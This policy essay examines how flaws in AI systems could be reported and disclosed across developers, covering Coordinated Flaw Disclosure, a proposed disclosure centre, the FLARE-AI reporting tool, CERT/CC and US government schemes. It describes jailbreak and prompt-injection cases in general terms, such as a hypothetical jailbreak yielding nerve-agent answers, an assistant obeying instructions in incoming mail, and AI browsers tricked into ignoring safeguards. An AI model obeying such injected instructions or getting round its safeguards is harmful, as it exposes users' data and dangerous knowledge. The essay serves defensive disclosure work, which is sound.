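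The proposal has a "common use" clause to stop developers from avoiding reports by promising very little. Under this clause, a use of a general-purpose model comes into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never intended it. Cattell and colleagues do not set the threshold. They would let each company identify common uses at first, and perhaps hand the task to an independent body later.

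Organisers tested the process at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter, WildGuard. The organisers had deliberately written a model card whose claims no model could meet. Software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

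Even so, the adjudicators sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic problem. In software security, one working exploit is normally enough. Several participants learned to build a statistical case, but only after repeated discussions with the adjudicators, which a permanent programme receiving reports online would struggle to offer.

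The trial did little to test independent adjudication, because the people who ruled on reports came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme. Volunteers did, however, help participants argue their side.

It also showed that when flaws are defined by the card, they can be addressed by changing the card instead of the model. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, when a reader could reasonably take the card to support that use. The adjudicators changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. But it does not change the model's answers, so people who never read the card are no safer. If enough people asked for legal advice, the common-use clause could bring it back into scope, which would renew the pressure to change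 the model.

### A centre for flaws that transfer

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure deals with one developer at a time, while the 2025 proposal from researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions is aimed at flaws that several developers share. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the proposal's three parts: a standard report form with rules of conduct for testers, legal protection for testers who follow the rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would be a public clearinghouse where anyone could look up known flaws and what developers had done about them.

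Ruth Appel, a lead author of the proposal, explains that systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways often share flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, reckon that a responsible researcher might want to report such a flaw to a dozen organisations and that filling in their forms could take a day or more.

The centre would send each report to the organisations that subscribe to its tags. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives an example in which Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models, and government agencies subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". A report with both tags would go to Meta and the agencies. The centre would not have to draw up a mailing list for each report, and an agency interested in one kind of harm would not have to follow every model.

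Tags work less well when nobody has recognised that a flaw transfers to other models, and these are the flaws that most need a centre. Lauren McIlvenny leads the AI Security Incident Response Team at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organisation. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she points out that people who find a flaw in one system do not check whether other vendors' systems have it too. If the finder tags only one model, only that model's developer and the relevant agencies get the report, unless somebody tests other models and adds tags for them.

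In April 2025 the group that proposed the centre was discussing a pilot with possible partners. Some members of the group have since released FLARE-AI, a reporting system that can send one report to several organisations without storing it centrally.

### One jailbreak, five developers

Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that makes two developers' chatbots answer most of the questions they should refuse, including questions about making nerve agents. Models from three other developers have the same weakness, but the researcher has not tested them. Four of the five developers run their models on their own servers. The fifth releases its model for download, and its model card lists jailbreaks as a known problem the developer does not plan to fix.

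A researcher reporting a vulnerability gives the centre the technique, the models and versions, and the success rates. The centre also needs to know whether the researcher has already posted the technique or is about to. Longpre and colleagues heard from coordinators that this was critical for setting priorities, but found that only two of the twelve reporting systems they examined collected this information.

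Evidence of a vulnerability can itself be dangerous or illegal to hold. The most convincing proof that the jailbreak works would be a correct recipe for a nerve agent, which the centre should not want in its files. If the technique also made an image generator produce child sexual abuse material, possessing the proof could be a crime. FLARE-AI's form directs people with such material to the authorities instead of accepting it. For the recipe, the centre would have to choose between accepting the full answer, a redacted version or only the prompt. Cattell and colleagues ask for samples and outputs but don't address this choice.

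Next, somebody has to validate the report. The centre's staff might put 200 forbidden requests to each chatbot, first in plain words and then with the technique. If a chatbot answers 4 requests in plain words and 130 with the technique, the technique clearly works. A chemist would still have to check that the answers are correct. The adjudicators at DEF CON had to work out whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous or illegal substance, and McGregor and colleagues expect more specialised questions when reports come from a wider public.

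Staff who run such tests would break many developers' terms of use and could lose their accounts. The 2025 proposal calls for protection against lawsuits and account bans, but developers would have to grant it. The centre could instead ask each developer to check the report, but a developer that finds nothing wrong would be judging its own product. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure allows an appeal to the panel. A report involving five developers could lead to five appeals, each judged against a different card, and Coordinated Flaw Disclosure has no rule for combining the results.

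Finding out who else is affected is harder still. The tags alert only the first two developers. The centre could test other models itself, which costs money and has no obvious stopping point, or it could send the technique to every major developer and ask. Asking is quicker, but it gives any developer whose model is immune a working attack on its rivals. The tags create a similar risk, because Majumdar and colleagues do not specify who may subscribe to which ones. If a developer is among the 36% without a disclosure policy, the centre may not know whom to contact.

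Many other companies build products on these five models. CSET expected much of the responsibility for dealing with machine-learning flaws to shift from vendors to users. A bank whose customer-service assistant runs on one of the models might well want to add its own filter before the flaw becomes public. But warning every such company could mean telling thousands of people, and the flaw would not stay secret for long. The centre would need a rule for deciding which users to warn early, and none of the proposals includes one.

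The centre would need to decide when the embargo ends. Cattell and colleagues cite a 90-day precedent, in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data, told OpenAI privately and published when the 90 days were up. Setting a date is simple with one developer, but harder when several are notified at different times. Suppose the centre notifies two developers on 1 March and, after testing, another three on 31 March. A common deadline of 30 May would leave the later three only 60 days. Separate 90-day deadlines would allow publication about the first two chatbots a month before the others are ready, revealing a technique that works on all five.

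A common deadline is probably better, perhaps with a short extension for the later three. Somebody would still need the authority to end the embargo early if the technique appeared on a forum in April. The centre could only give the researcher reasons to wait, such as credit and evidence that the developers were making progress, because it could not stop them from publishing.

By mid-May, the four developers with hosted models have introduced new filters. On the first chatbot, the technique's success rate falls from 65% to 2%, but an attacker who automates the attempts would probably still get through. The centre would have to decide whether to record the flaw as fixed.

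Cattell and colleagues propose a system that keeps the examples from each accepted report and reruns them on later versions of the model, which would catch flaws that return after an update. They also suggest that developers add the examples to their training data. However, a model trained on those exact prompts might pass every rerun even if paraphrased versions still triggered the flaw. The centre could address this by withholding some of the prompts from developers and testing with those, but the proposal does not include this step.

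The fifth developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Its card also excludes jailbreaks, so under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure it has no flaw to fix and no clear reason to respect the embargo. The adjudicators can call for public disclosure of behaviour outside a card's scope if the use is common and the harm serious enough. Disclosure here would put pressure on the developer, but it would also tell attackers about a model that nobody can fully repair.

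The centre would have to decide how much detail to publish. Publishing the full technique would let companies test their own products and other researchers check the fixes, but it would also give attackers a method that works on every downloaded copy and occasionally on the hosted models. A vague notice would be safer but less useful, like the CERT/CC notice of 2025, which left most developers' status "unknown". The centre could improve on that notice without revealing the technique by publishing its own dated test results for each model, including the number of attempts. After the DEF CON trial, McGregor and colleagues still considered it an open question what to disclose, when, and what the vendor should have to mitigate.

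### How the proposals compare

The last column of the table follows the descriptions of the centre by Stanford HAI and by Majumdar and colleagues.

| | Dempsey and Grotto (2021) | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (2024) | Disclosure Coordination Center (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attacks on AI systems, as a kind of software vulnerability | Any behaviour that contradicts the system's card, including bias | Flaws in general-purpose AI, including bias and hallucination |
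| Host | Existing vendor programmes and government agencies | Developers, with an independent panel for appeals | None named |
| Funding | No new body to fund | Not specified | Not specified |
| Power over developers | Indirect, through government contracts | Panel can recognise a flaw that the developer rejected | Public record of developers' responses |
| Publication rule | As in existing disclosure policies | 90 days cited as a precedent | Public list of known flaws, with no stated deadline |
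| Access to unfixed flaws | Vendor and any coordinator, as now | Finder and developer, plus the panel on appeal | Subscribers to the matching tags |

Nobody in any of the three arrangements could force a developer to fix a model. Government buyers could refuse to sign a contract, and the panel or the centre could embarrass a company publicly. That pressure may be enough to get a fix from a well-known developer with business customers, but it would have less effect on a small company or an anonymous group that releases models for download.

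The missing host and funder are serious gaps because they affect whether developers would trust the centre with their secrets. If developers paid for it, the centre would depend on the companies whose failures it publishes. If a government paid, developers might worry that regulators would read the files they submitted, and foreign companies might not take part. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central coordinator needs governance that groups with competing interests can trust, but they do not propose a design.

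CERT/CC is the most obvious candidate to host the centre. It already coordinates among vendors, and its parent institute's AI team can help review reports. Another possibility is NIST, which would run a voluntary reporting programme under the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026.

### The risk of a central store

A database of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that people could abuse the system for distributing reports unless it has proper access controls. The risk is familiar from software, where coordinators and bounty platforms already hold details of unfixed bugs. It is probably worse for AI, because a jailbreak is often ordinary text that a thief can paste into a chatbot without further engineering, and because AI flaws may stay unfixed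 for longer, which makes the database larger. If a centre receives 20 reports a month and each flaw takes three months to fix, it holds about 60 unfixed flaws at any time, or about 240 if each takes a year.

Protecting the database would address only part of the risk, because every recipient also has a copy of the report. If, for illustration, a report goes to twelve organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). A researcher who emails the same twelve organisations takes the same risk, so this is a reason to keep the list of recipients short, whoever sends the report.

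The centre could reduce the damage from a break-in by storing less. FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally, but a coordinator without records cannot notice that three people have reported the same technique or check whether a developer replied. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a general description and each developer's status, and leave the working prompts with the finder and the developers. The centre would then have to ask for the prompts each time it retested a model.

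### Who decides what counts as a flaw

Longpre and colleagues also concede that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgments about how AI should behave, and that others may dispute theirs. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, developers make most of these judgments when they write the cards. That makes many disputes easier to settle, but the requirements within a card can still conflict. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a system meant to be politically unbiased and to enforce a content policy. If one political group breaks the policy far more often than another, the system may be unable to do both.

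Adjudicators also bring their own judgments. At DEF CON they found that an answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and that some material, such as certain depictions of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. A centre serving developers and users in many countries would see such cases regularly.

Accepting every kind of report, as FLARE-AI does, avoids turning people away, but somebody still has to decide which reports deserve attention. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that a federal database with sweeping requirements would burden developers, gather information of little use and invite lawsuits. He would prefer to concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A voluntary centre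 would burden developers less, but the concern about lawsuits still applies, since a plaintiff could cite a public entry that calls a product flawed.

The centre could lower the stakes by publishing its measurements alongside the developer's reply, without ruling on whether the behaviour is a flaw. This would be enough for the nerve-agent jailbreak, because hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should give out the recipe. It would work less well for a complaint of political bias, because the tester's choice of questions depends on what they consider a neutral answer.

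## Can one report reach everyone affected without a new centre?

A new disclosure centre would need a host, funding and the developers' trust before it could pass on its first report. FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released as a demo on 1 July 2026, instead relies on organisations that already receive reports. A person describes a flaw once on its website, and the software prepares a report for the developers, coordinators and databases they select. FLARE-AI handles only delivery, leaving the recipients to check the reports, agree on an embargo and publish.

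### Twelve existing systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before designing their own form. Developers run four: Anthropic and Google have one each, and OpenAI has two. CERT/CC, CISA and the non-profit research organisation MITRE run one each. The other five are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AIAAIC repository of AI controversies, Mozilla's bug bounty platform 0DIN, and a reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

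Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. OpenAI's security form is the shortest, with 7 fields, and the form for MITRE's ATLAS project is the longest, with 53. A longer form does not collect proportionally more information. The team listed the kinds of detail a report might contain, such as severity or steps to reproduce the flaw, and found that OpenAI's form covered 11 of them while MITRE's covered 19.

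Some of the counts depend on which form the team picked for each organisation. For CISA, it picked the cybersecurity incident form, which does not allow anonymity. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, however, people could report vulnerabilities anonymously through CERT/CC's platform. The OECD framework has no public form, although some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

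Longpre and colleagues identify five problems. Reporting channels are hard to find and often leave people unsure whether they can stay anonymous or what will happen to their report. Organisations disagree about what is reportable and how to classify it. Google, for example, recognises four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three. Their forms ask for different details, so a report written for one recipient may not suit another. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Finally, few reporting systems tell people what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

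FLARE-AI's website includes a directory that makes the channels somewhat easier to find. It lists 15 reporting systems, explains when to use each and lets people sort them by the kinds of flaw they accept. The directory would help even people who don't fill in the form.

A shared form could also save a lot of repetition. A researcher who reports one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme and CERT/CC has to complete at least 30 required fields, whereas FLARE-AI requires six. The real saving is smaller, because CERT/CC alone requires 13 fields, and software that converts the six answers to CERT/CC's format cannot fill in what the reporter never provided. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back with questions.

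### What reporters and recipients wanted

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people at AI developers, six at incident databases and four at CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Security researchers also used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Twelve of the 14 academics worked at universities that also employed some of the paper's authors, so this was not an independent review. Most of the organisations were North American or European. The consultation is still useful evidence of what people who send and receive reports need from each other.

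People who send reports wanted a short form, because they feared that many required fields would put people off, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers asked for a way to identify the session, so they could find the conversation in their logs. They also asked for the reporter's country, because it can affect their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Academics pointed out that outsiders cannot always answer the questions on a form. One section was about whether training data or a hidden system prompt had caused the flaw, which hardly anyone outside the company could say for a closed model.

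The team settled on a few required fields, with more questions where an earlier answer made them relevant. The first design required contact details, but the team later made them optional. This protects people who fear retaliation, but recipients cannot ask anonymous reporters questions or agree on a publication date with them.

Recipients also wanted fixed categories, which make reports easy to sort, while reporters wanted room to describe problems that nobody had foreseen, so the final form has both menus and text boxes. It has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because academics noted that a chatbot's excessive flattery might do little harm to one user but a great deal across a population. The team changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original could read as an admission that the reporter had broken the rules.

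### From three questions to a list of recipients

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and bad intent sort the report into one of four types, shown here with examples.

| | No bad intent needed | Someone with bad intent could use it |
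|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Real-world incident: a hiring model has marked down older applicants | Security incident: an attacker has stolen invoices through prompt injection |
| **No harm so far** | Hazard: a chatbot recommends wrong drug doses in a test | Vulnerability: a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent |

Recipients do not have to accept these labels. FLARE-AI treats the nerve-agent jailbreak as a vulnerability because an attacker could use it, whereas OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. Reporters can file without knowing either definition, which removes one common reason for giving up.

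The type of report determines which questions follow. Somebody reporting a hazard, for instance, does not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. Every report must include the affected system, the kind of flaw, a description, its impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. People with more to say can complete up to 30 fields. The software also reuses earlier answers, so a reporter who selects a particular chatbot sees links to its developer's usage policies.

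The finished report is a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that a developer's software can pick out details such as the affected model or the severity without anyone retyping them. Conversion tools put the report into other formats for recipients that use them.

The labels help only if they are correct. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report on an attack that recovers part of a model's internal weights through OpenAI's programming interface. The affected model is labelled GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Either label would direct the report to OpenAI. But if a reporter chose a model from the wrong company, the software would suggest the wrong recipients, and only the reporter would see the list before delivery.

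By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports on its servers. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have the software deliver it to any of dozens of organisations through their APIs or official email addresses. The software preselects recipients based on the model and the kind of flaw, so, like the centre's tags, it is likely to miss developers whose models nobody has tested. But the reporter makes the final selection and can add them.

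The full design also lets recipients retrieve reports and send status updates to reporters. Somebody would have to keep the records for this, and Longpre and colleagues leave open who.

### What the databases can do with a report

Some possible recipients collect cases but cannot repair anything. The AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, gathers incidents that have appeared in the news. Entry 1697, listed on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. The harm was serious, but it came from a person's misuse of the system, and the developer may have had no flaw to fix.

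AVID accepts cases from the public and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. MITRE's ATLAS project catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, and its form is for attacks that have taken place. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards alongside its reporting framework. A newly discovered jailbreak that has harmed nobody fits AVID best, while a biased hiring model that journalists have written about fits AIID.

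These collections can help researchers and other developers notice patterns that they could not see if reports stayed in private inboxes. But the collections exist to publish information, and a jailbreak that still works on several chatbots should stay private for a while. FLARE-AI's design handles this by giving incident databases only the public information and developers the full technical details. This is sensible, but someone must decide correctly what is safe to make public. Even a one-line entry about a kind of role-play that defeats five chatbots would give attackers a starting point.

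### Illegal material

Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a strict liability offence, meaning it is a crime whatever the person's reason. A system that sends one report containing such material to a dozen recipients could therefore make all of them guilty of the offence.

Anyone who answers yes to FLARE-AI's third opening question gets directions to the appropriate authorities and cannot continue with the ordinary form. Child safety experts warned the team that reporters might put the same problem under different headings, so the directions also appear when someone selects related categories, such as harms to children.

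The experts recommended two parallel reports. One would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The other would go to FLARE-AI and name the affected model but contain no illegal material. Some suggested removing free text from this second report, because a detailed description could itself count as distribution.

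Blocking the whole report is safer for FLARE-AI and its recipients, but the developer then has to hear about the flaw in some other way, and so do other developers whose image generators may have the same weakness. A short report containing only menu choices would carry little legal risk and would identify the model to examine. It seems worth adding, provided that lawyers in the relevant countries agree.

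The opening questions do not cover an AI system's answer that is itself dangerous, such as a nerve-agent recipe, which a reporter could attach as evidence and send to every organisation on the list. Warning reporters to describe such an answer without including it would reduce the danger and take almost no effort.

### The connection to CERT/CC

Among FLARE-AI's recipients, CERT/CC comes closest to doing the work of a disclosure centre. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a software engineer at its Software Engineering Institute connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform for managing cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they contact the affected developers and companies that have built the model into their products. They can also assign CVE IDs and publish notices.

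Delivering a report to VINCE does not guarantee any of this. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* says that a new report is marked as pending until coordinators decide whether to take the case. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, only people with a VINCE account can take part in a case. Reporters can open an account after reporting, but only with the email address they gave in the report. Someone who leaves FLARE-AI's optional contact field blank may therefore be unable to follow the case or answer the developers' questions.

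On 17 September 2026, eleven weeks after FLARE-AI's launch, CISA opened VINCE-NT, its own replacement for VINCE, the platform it had sponsored since 2020 (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA told organisations to update their reporting procedures and planned to move active cases across within weeks (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

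CERT/CC and CISA now take reports through separate portals. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT since 17 November. The old portal still leads to CERT/CC, which continues to handle cases involving several vendors. In November it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), about an ordinary software flaw. FLARE-AI's existing link should therefore still reach CERT/CC, but reports sent that way no longer count as reports to CISA. No link between FLARE-AI and VINCE-NT seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

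A new link might not help much with jailbreaks. French quotes a CISA statement that describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID". CERT/CC, by contrast, published notices about jailbreaks without CVE IDs in 2025. If CISA applies its description strictly, the divided platform leaves CERT/CC as the main American coordinator for such flaws.

### Five months after the launch

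Longpre and colleagues present a survey, a design and feedback on prototypes. They leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads people to file more reports, recipients to triage them faster or developers to fix more flaws. Their sessions with security researchers uncovered confusing terms and missing options, such as a way to answer "unknown". But the participants were experts describing flaws they had already found, and an ordinary user who has received one alarming answer from a chatbot may find the form much harder to fill in.

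Delivery was also incomplete at launch. Zhu and colleagues explain that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the demo produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter had to send the file. No figures seem to have appeared since on how many reports people have filed or what developers did about them. That is not a serious mark against a five-month-old demo, but the case for FLARE-AI still rests on its design and its partners' promises.

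*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), a WIRED article, reports support for FLARE-AI from two outside experts. Jessica Ji of CSET called it "a really good initiative". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thought many developers could use it, but warned that such schemes can attract a flood of reports, many of them minor, and that they need the backing of credible organisations.

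Knight also describes a case in which FLARE-AI wasn't needed. The security company LayerX found a way to trick several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into ignoring their safeguards, and says that the companies responsible have fixed the problem. A security company has time to contact several vendors. FLARE-AI would probably help more with reports from an academic or a hobbyist, who might otherwise write to only one developer or post the flaw on social media.

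A fairly simple trial could test this. The organisers could give researchers a flaw that affects several models, ask half to report it through FLARE-AI and the other half through the ordinary channels, and count how many affected developers had acknowledged it a month later.

### What happens after delivery

Chowdhury's worry about a flood of reports is more serious for a system that only delivers reports than for a coordinator that also checks them. Suppose, for illustration, that people file 100 reports a month, each goes to 12 organisations, and a first check takes half an hour. The recipients spend a total of 600 hours checking them. If a coordinator checks each report first and rejects 80, it spends 50 hours and the recipients spend 120 on the remaining 20, for a total of 170. The gap grows with the share of bad reports, and FLARE-AI makes these easier to send.

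Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that many reports would be near-copies with slightly different prompts, and suggested finding them with software that compares the reports' meaning, which would also require stored reports. In CISA's process, analysts check for duplicates by hand, searching existing CVE records and old cases before they open a new case and put the researcher in touch with the vendor. Bean (2026), who heads the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA, describes this process in the talk *Insights into the CVD Process*.

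FLARE-AI also has no way to set an embargo. Its form records whether and when the reporter intends to publish, which in the sample report is within 30 days. Each recipient can see this and may ask for more time, but a reporter who has written to twelve developers could have to negotiate with each one separately. CERT/CC brings the parties to a case into one shared space, where they can communicate directly and agree on a publication date.

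Reporters also disagree about how much warning developers deserve. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Other reporters may have stricter rules or none. FLARE-AI can pass on whatever terms a reporter chooses, but it cannot reconcile the terms of two people who report the same flaw in the same week.

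FLARE-AI also cannot do much about a developer that ignores a report. It could send a reminder, but the developer would lose nothing by ignoring that too. CERT/CC tries to persuade unresponsive vendors to take part, and both CERT/CC and CISA can publish without their cooperation. A coordinator can also help a company that has no disclosure programme. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners allows such vendors to use an outside coordinator instead. More than a third of AI vendors have no disclosure policy, so this option could matter a good deal.

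FLARE-AI can get some of these benefits by sending reports to CERT/CC, and its design calls for flaws that affect many systems to trigger CERT/CC's multi-vendor process. But if the same report reaches CERT/CC, five developers and two databases at the same time, the developers may start work, reply to the reporter and make their own plans to publish before CERT/CC has decided whether to take the case. For a flaw that probably transfers, it would be better to send the report to CERT/CC first, and to the developers a few days later if CERT/CC declines. Reporters can already do this, but few people outside software security would think of it.

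Reports of some flaws have no obvious recipient. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The people who most need the warning are those whose computers the worm could infect, and neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC has a list of them.

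## What have governments proposed or built?

Unlike FLARE-AI and CERT/CC, governments can fine a developer that stays silent and warn people who have never heard of a disclosure programme. But so far, hardly any official scheme accepts reports of AI flaws from the outsiders who find them. The United States has extended its existing cyber channels to AI, planned an information-sharing centre that has yet to open, and built a clearinghouse for software bugs that AI tools discover. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, which is different from disclosing a flaw before it hurts anybody.

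### CISA's playbook for partners

In January 2025, CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's partnership with companies and other governments. According to CISA, the playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, which legal protections apply, and what the agency will do with the information.

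Suppose a bank in the partnership finds that an incoming email can make its AI assistant send out customers' files. The bank can tell CISA, which can look for the same weakness elsewhere and warn other partners. This requires no new organisation, and the staff involved already have experience with software bugs. A student who finds the same flaw is outside the partnership and would have to use CISA's ordinary disclosure process. The playbook is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover a hiring model that marks down older applicants, whoever reports it.

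A scheme built on existing relationships depends on the health of those relationships. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that President Trump had hollowed out CISA, ended an important collaboration mechanism and frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the AI security task force Trump announced in October. The playbook's procedures may still be sound, but CISA probably has fewer people to carry them out.

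### The AI-ISAC, still undecided

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. Water utilities, banks and hospitals each have one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC with two other federal offices. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, and expected its members to exchange information about several kinds of threat, including vulnerabilities in AI models.

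That last item would bring the AI-ISAC close to the disclosure centre that researchers have proposed. If a developer received a report of a jailbreak that might also work on four rival chatbots, it could use the AI-ISAC to alert their developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers alert one another now. But ISACs serve their members, so the person who discovered the jailbreak would still depend on the first developer to pass it on.

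The most recent official account of the plan dates from February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did and to satisfy industry enough that it would not feel the need to set up a parallel group later. The centre does not seem to have launched by early December 2026. A body with the same name announced its launch in October 2025, in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, but it appears unconnected to the federal plan.

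The existing ISAC for the technology industry thinks the new one for AI is unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. It adds that the government can already share any intelligence it has about AI-driven threats through trusted channels.

This argument works well for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, because a bank defends itself against those emails in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them. It is weaker for flaws in AI products. If a bank's own AI assistant obeys instructions in incoming mail, the assistant's developer must help fix it, and other users of the same model may have the same problem. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI and could take on this work, but it would need staff who can test models, and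 the main AI developers would have to take part. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*) that it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing", or that AI threats differ enough to need new ways of sharing information.

### Gold Eagle and the bugs that AI finds

The government moved much faster on ordinary software. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 30 days from 2 June to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. The Treasury manages it, with CISA and the Defense Department, and companies take part voluntarily.

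Gold Eagle handles software flaws that people find with AI, not flaws in AI. The order directs the clearinghouse to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, to discover and validate "software vulnerabilities", and to coordinate patches. This would cover a memory error in PyTorch, which is software, but not a jailbreak or a biased hiring model.

The clearinghouse's name can cause confusion on this point. Even the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the clearinghouse's purpose as centralising information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which could mean either kind. Another part of the order lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models to measure how well the models can attack computers. It does not set up a channel for reporting flaws in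 the models.

Gold Eagle still matters to people who report flaws in AI because it shared a platform with them at its launch. Press accounts disagree about the platform's name. CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* both call it VINTS, but give its full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* confirms that this is the full name of VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for its own cases. "VINTS" is probably a mishearing, since officials introduced the platform on a press call. CyberScoop also describes the platform as new. VINCE already existed, although the Software Engineering Institute was adding automation to handle more reports.

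Accounts also differ on where a report goes first. In July, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the core of the programme, through which anyone could report a vulnerability. A month later, Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told the same outlet that VINCE would take in reports, use AI to rank them and deliver them to CERT/CC. CISA's statement of 14 August instead put Gold Eagle first. Gold Eagle receives the reports, checks them and removes duplicates, and those that qualify then become cases in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

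According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA told people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE directly. This sorts reports by how someone found the bug rather than by what the bug is, so a researcher who spots a suspicious function by eye and then asks a model to write the exploit could reasonably pick either channel. The distinction makes sense only as a way to manage volume, because a company that scans a thousand programs overnight needs a bulk channel and the researcher does not.

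The arrangement changed again in September, when CISA opened VINCE-NT. Since reports to CERT/CC's portal no longer count as reports to CISA, Gold Eagle's cases have presumably moved to VINCE-NT too, though no public statement seems to confirm or rule this out. If they have moved, the clearinghouse is now less closely tied to CERT/CC than it was in July, and puts less strain on the people who review AI flaws.

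### What Gold Eagle suggests about a disclosure centre

A disclosure centre for AI flaws would need many of the same things as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The government was able to set up Gold Eagle in six weeks because it borrowed a working platform and used powers that agencies already had. A centre that had to write its own software and negotiate its own legal status would take much longer to set up.

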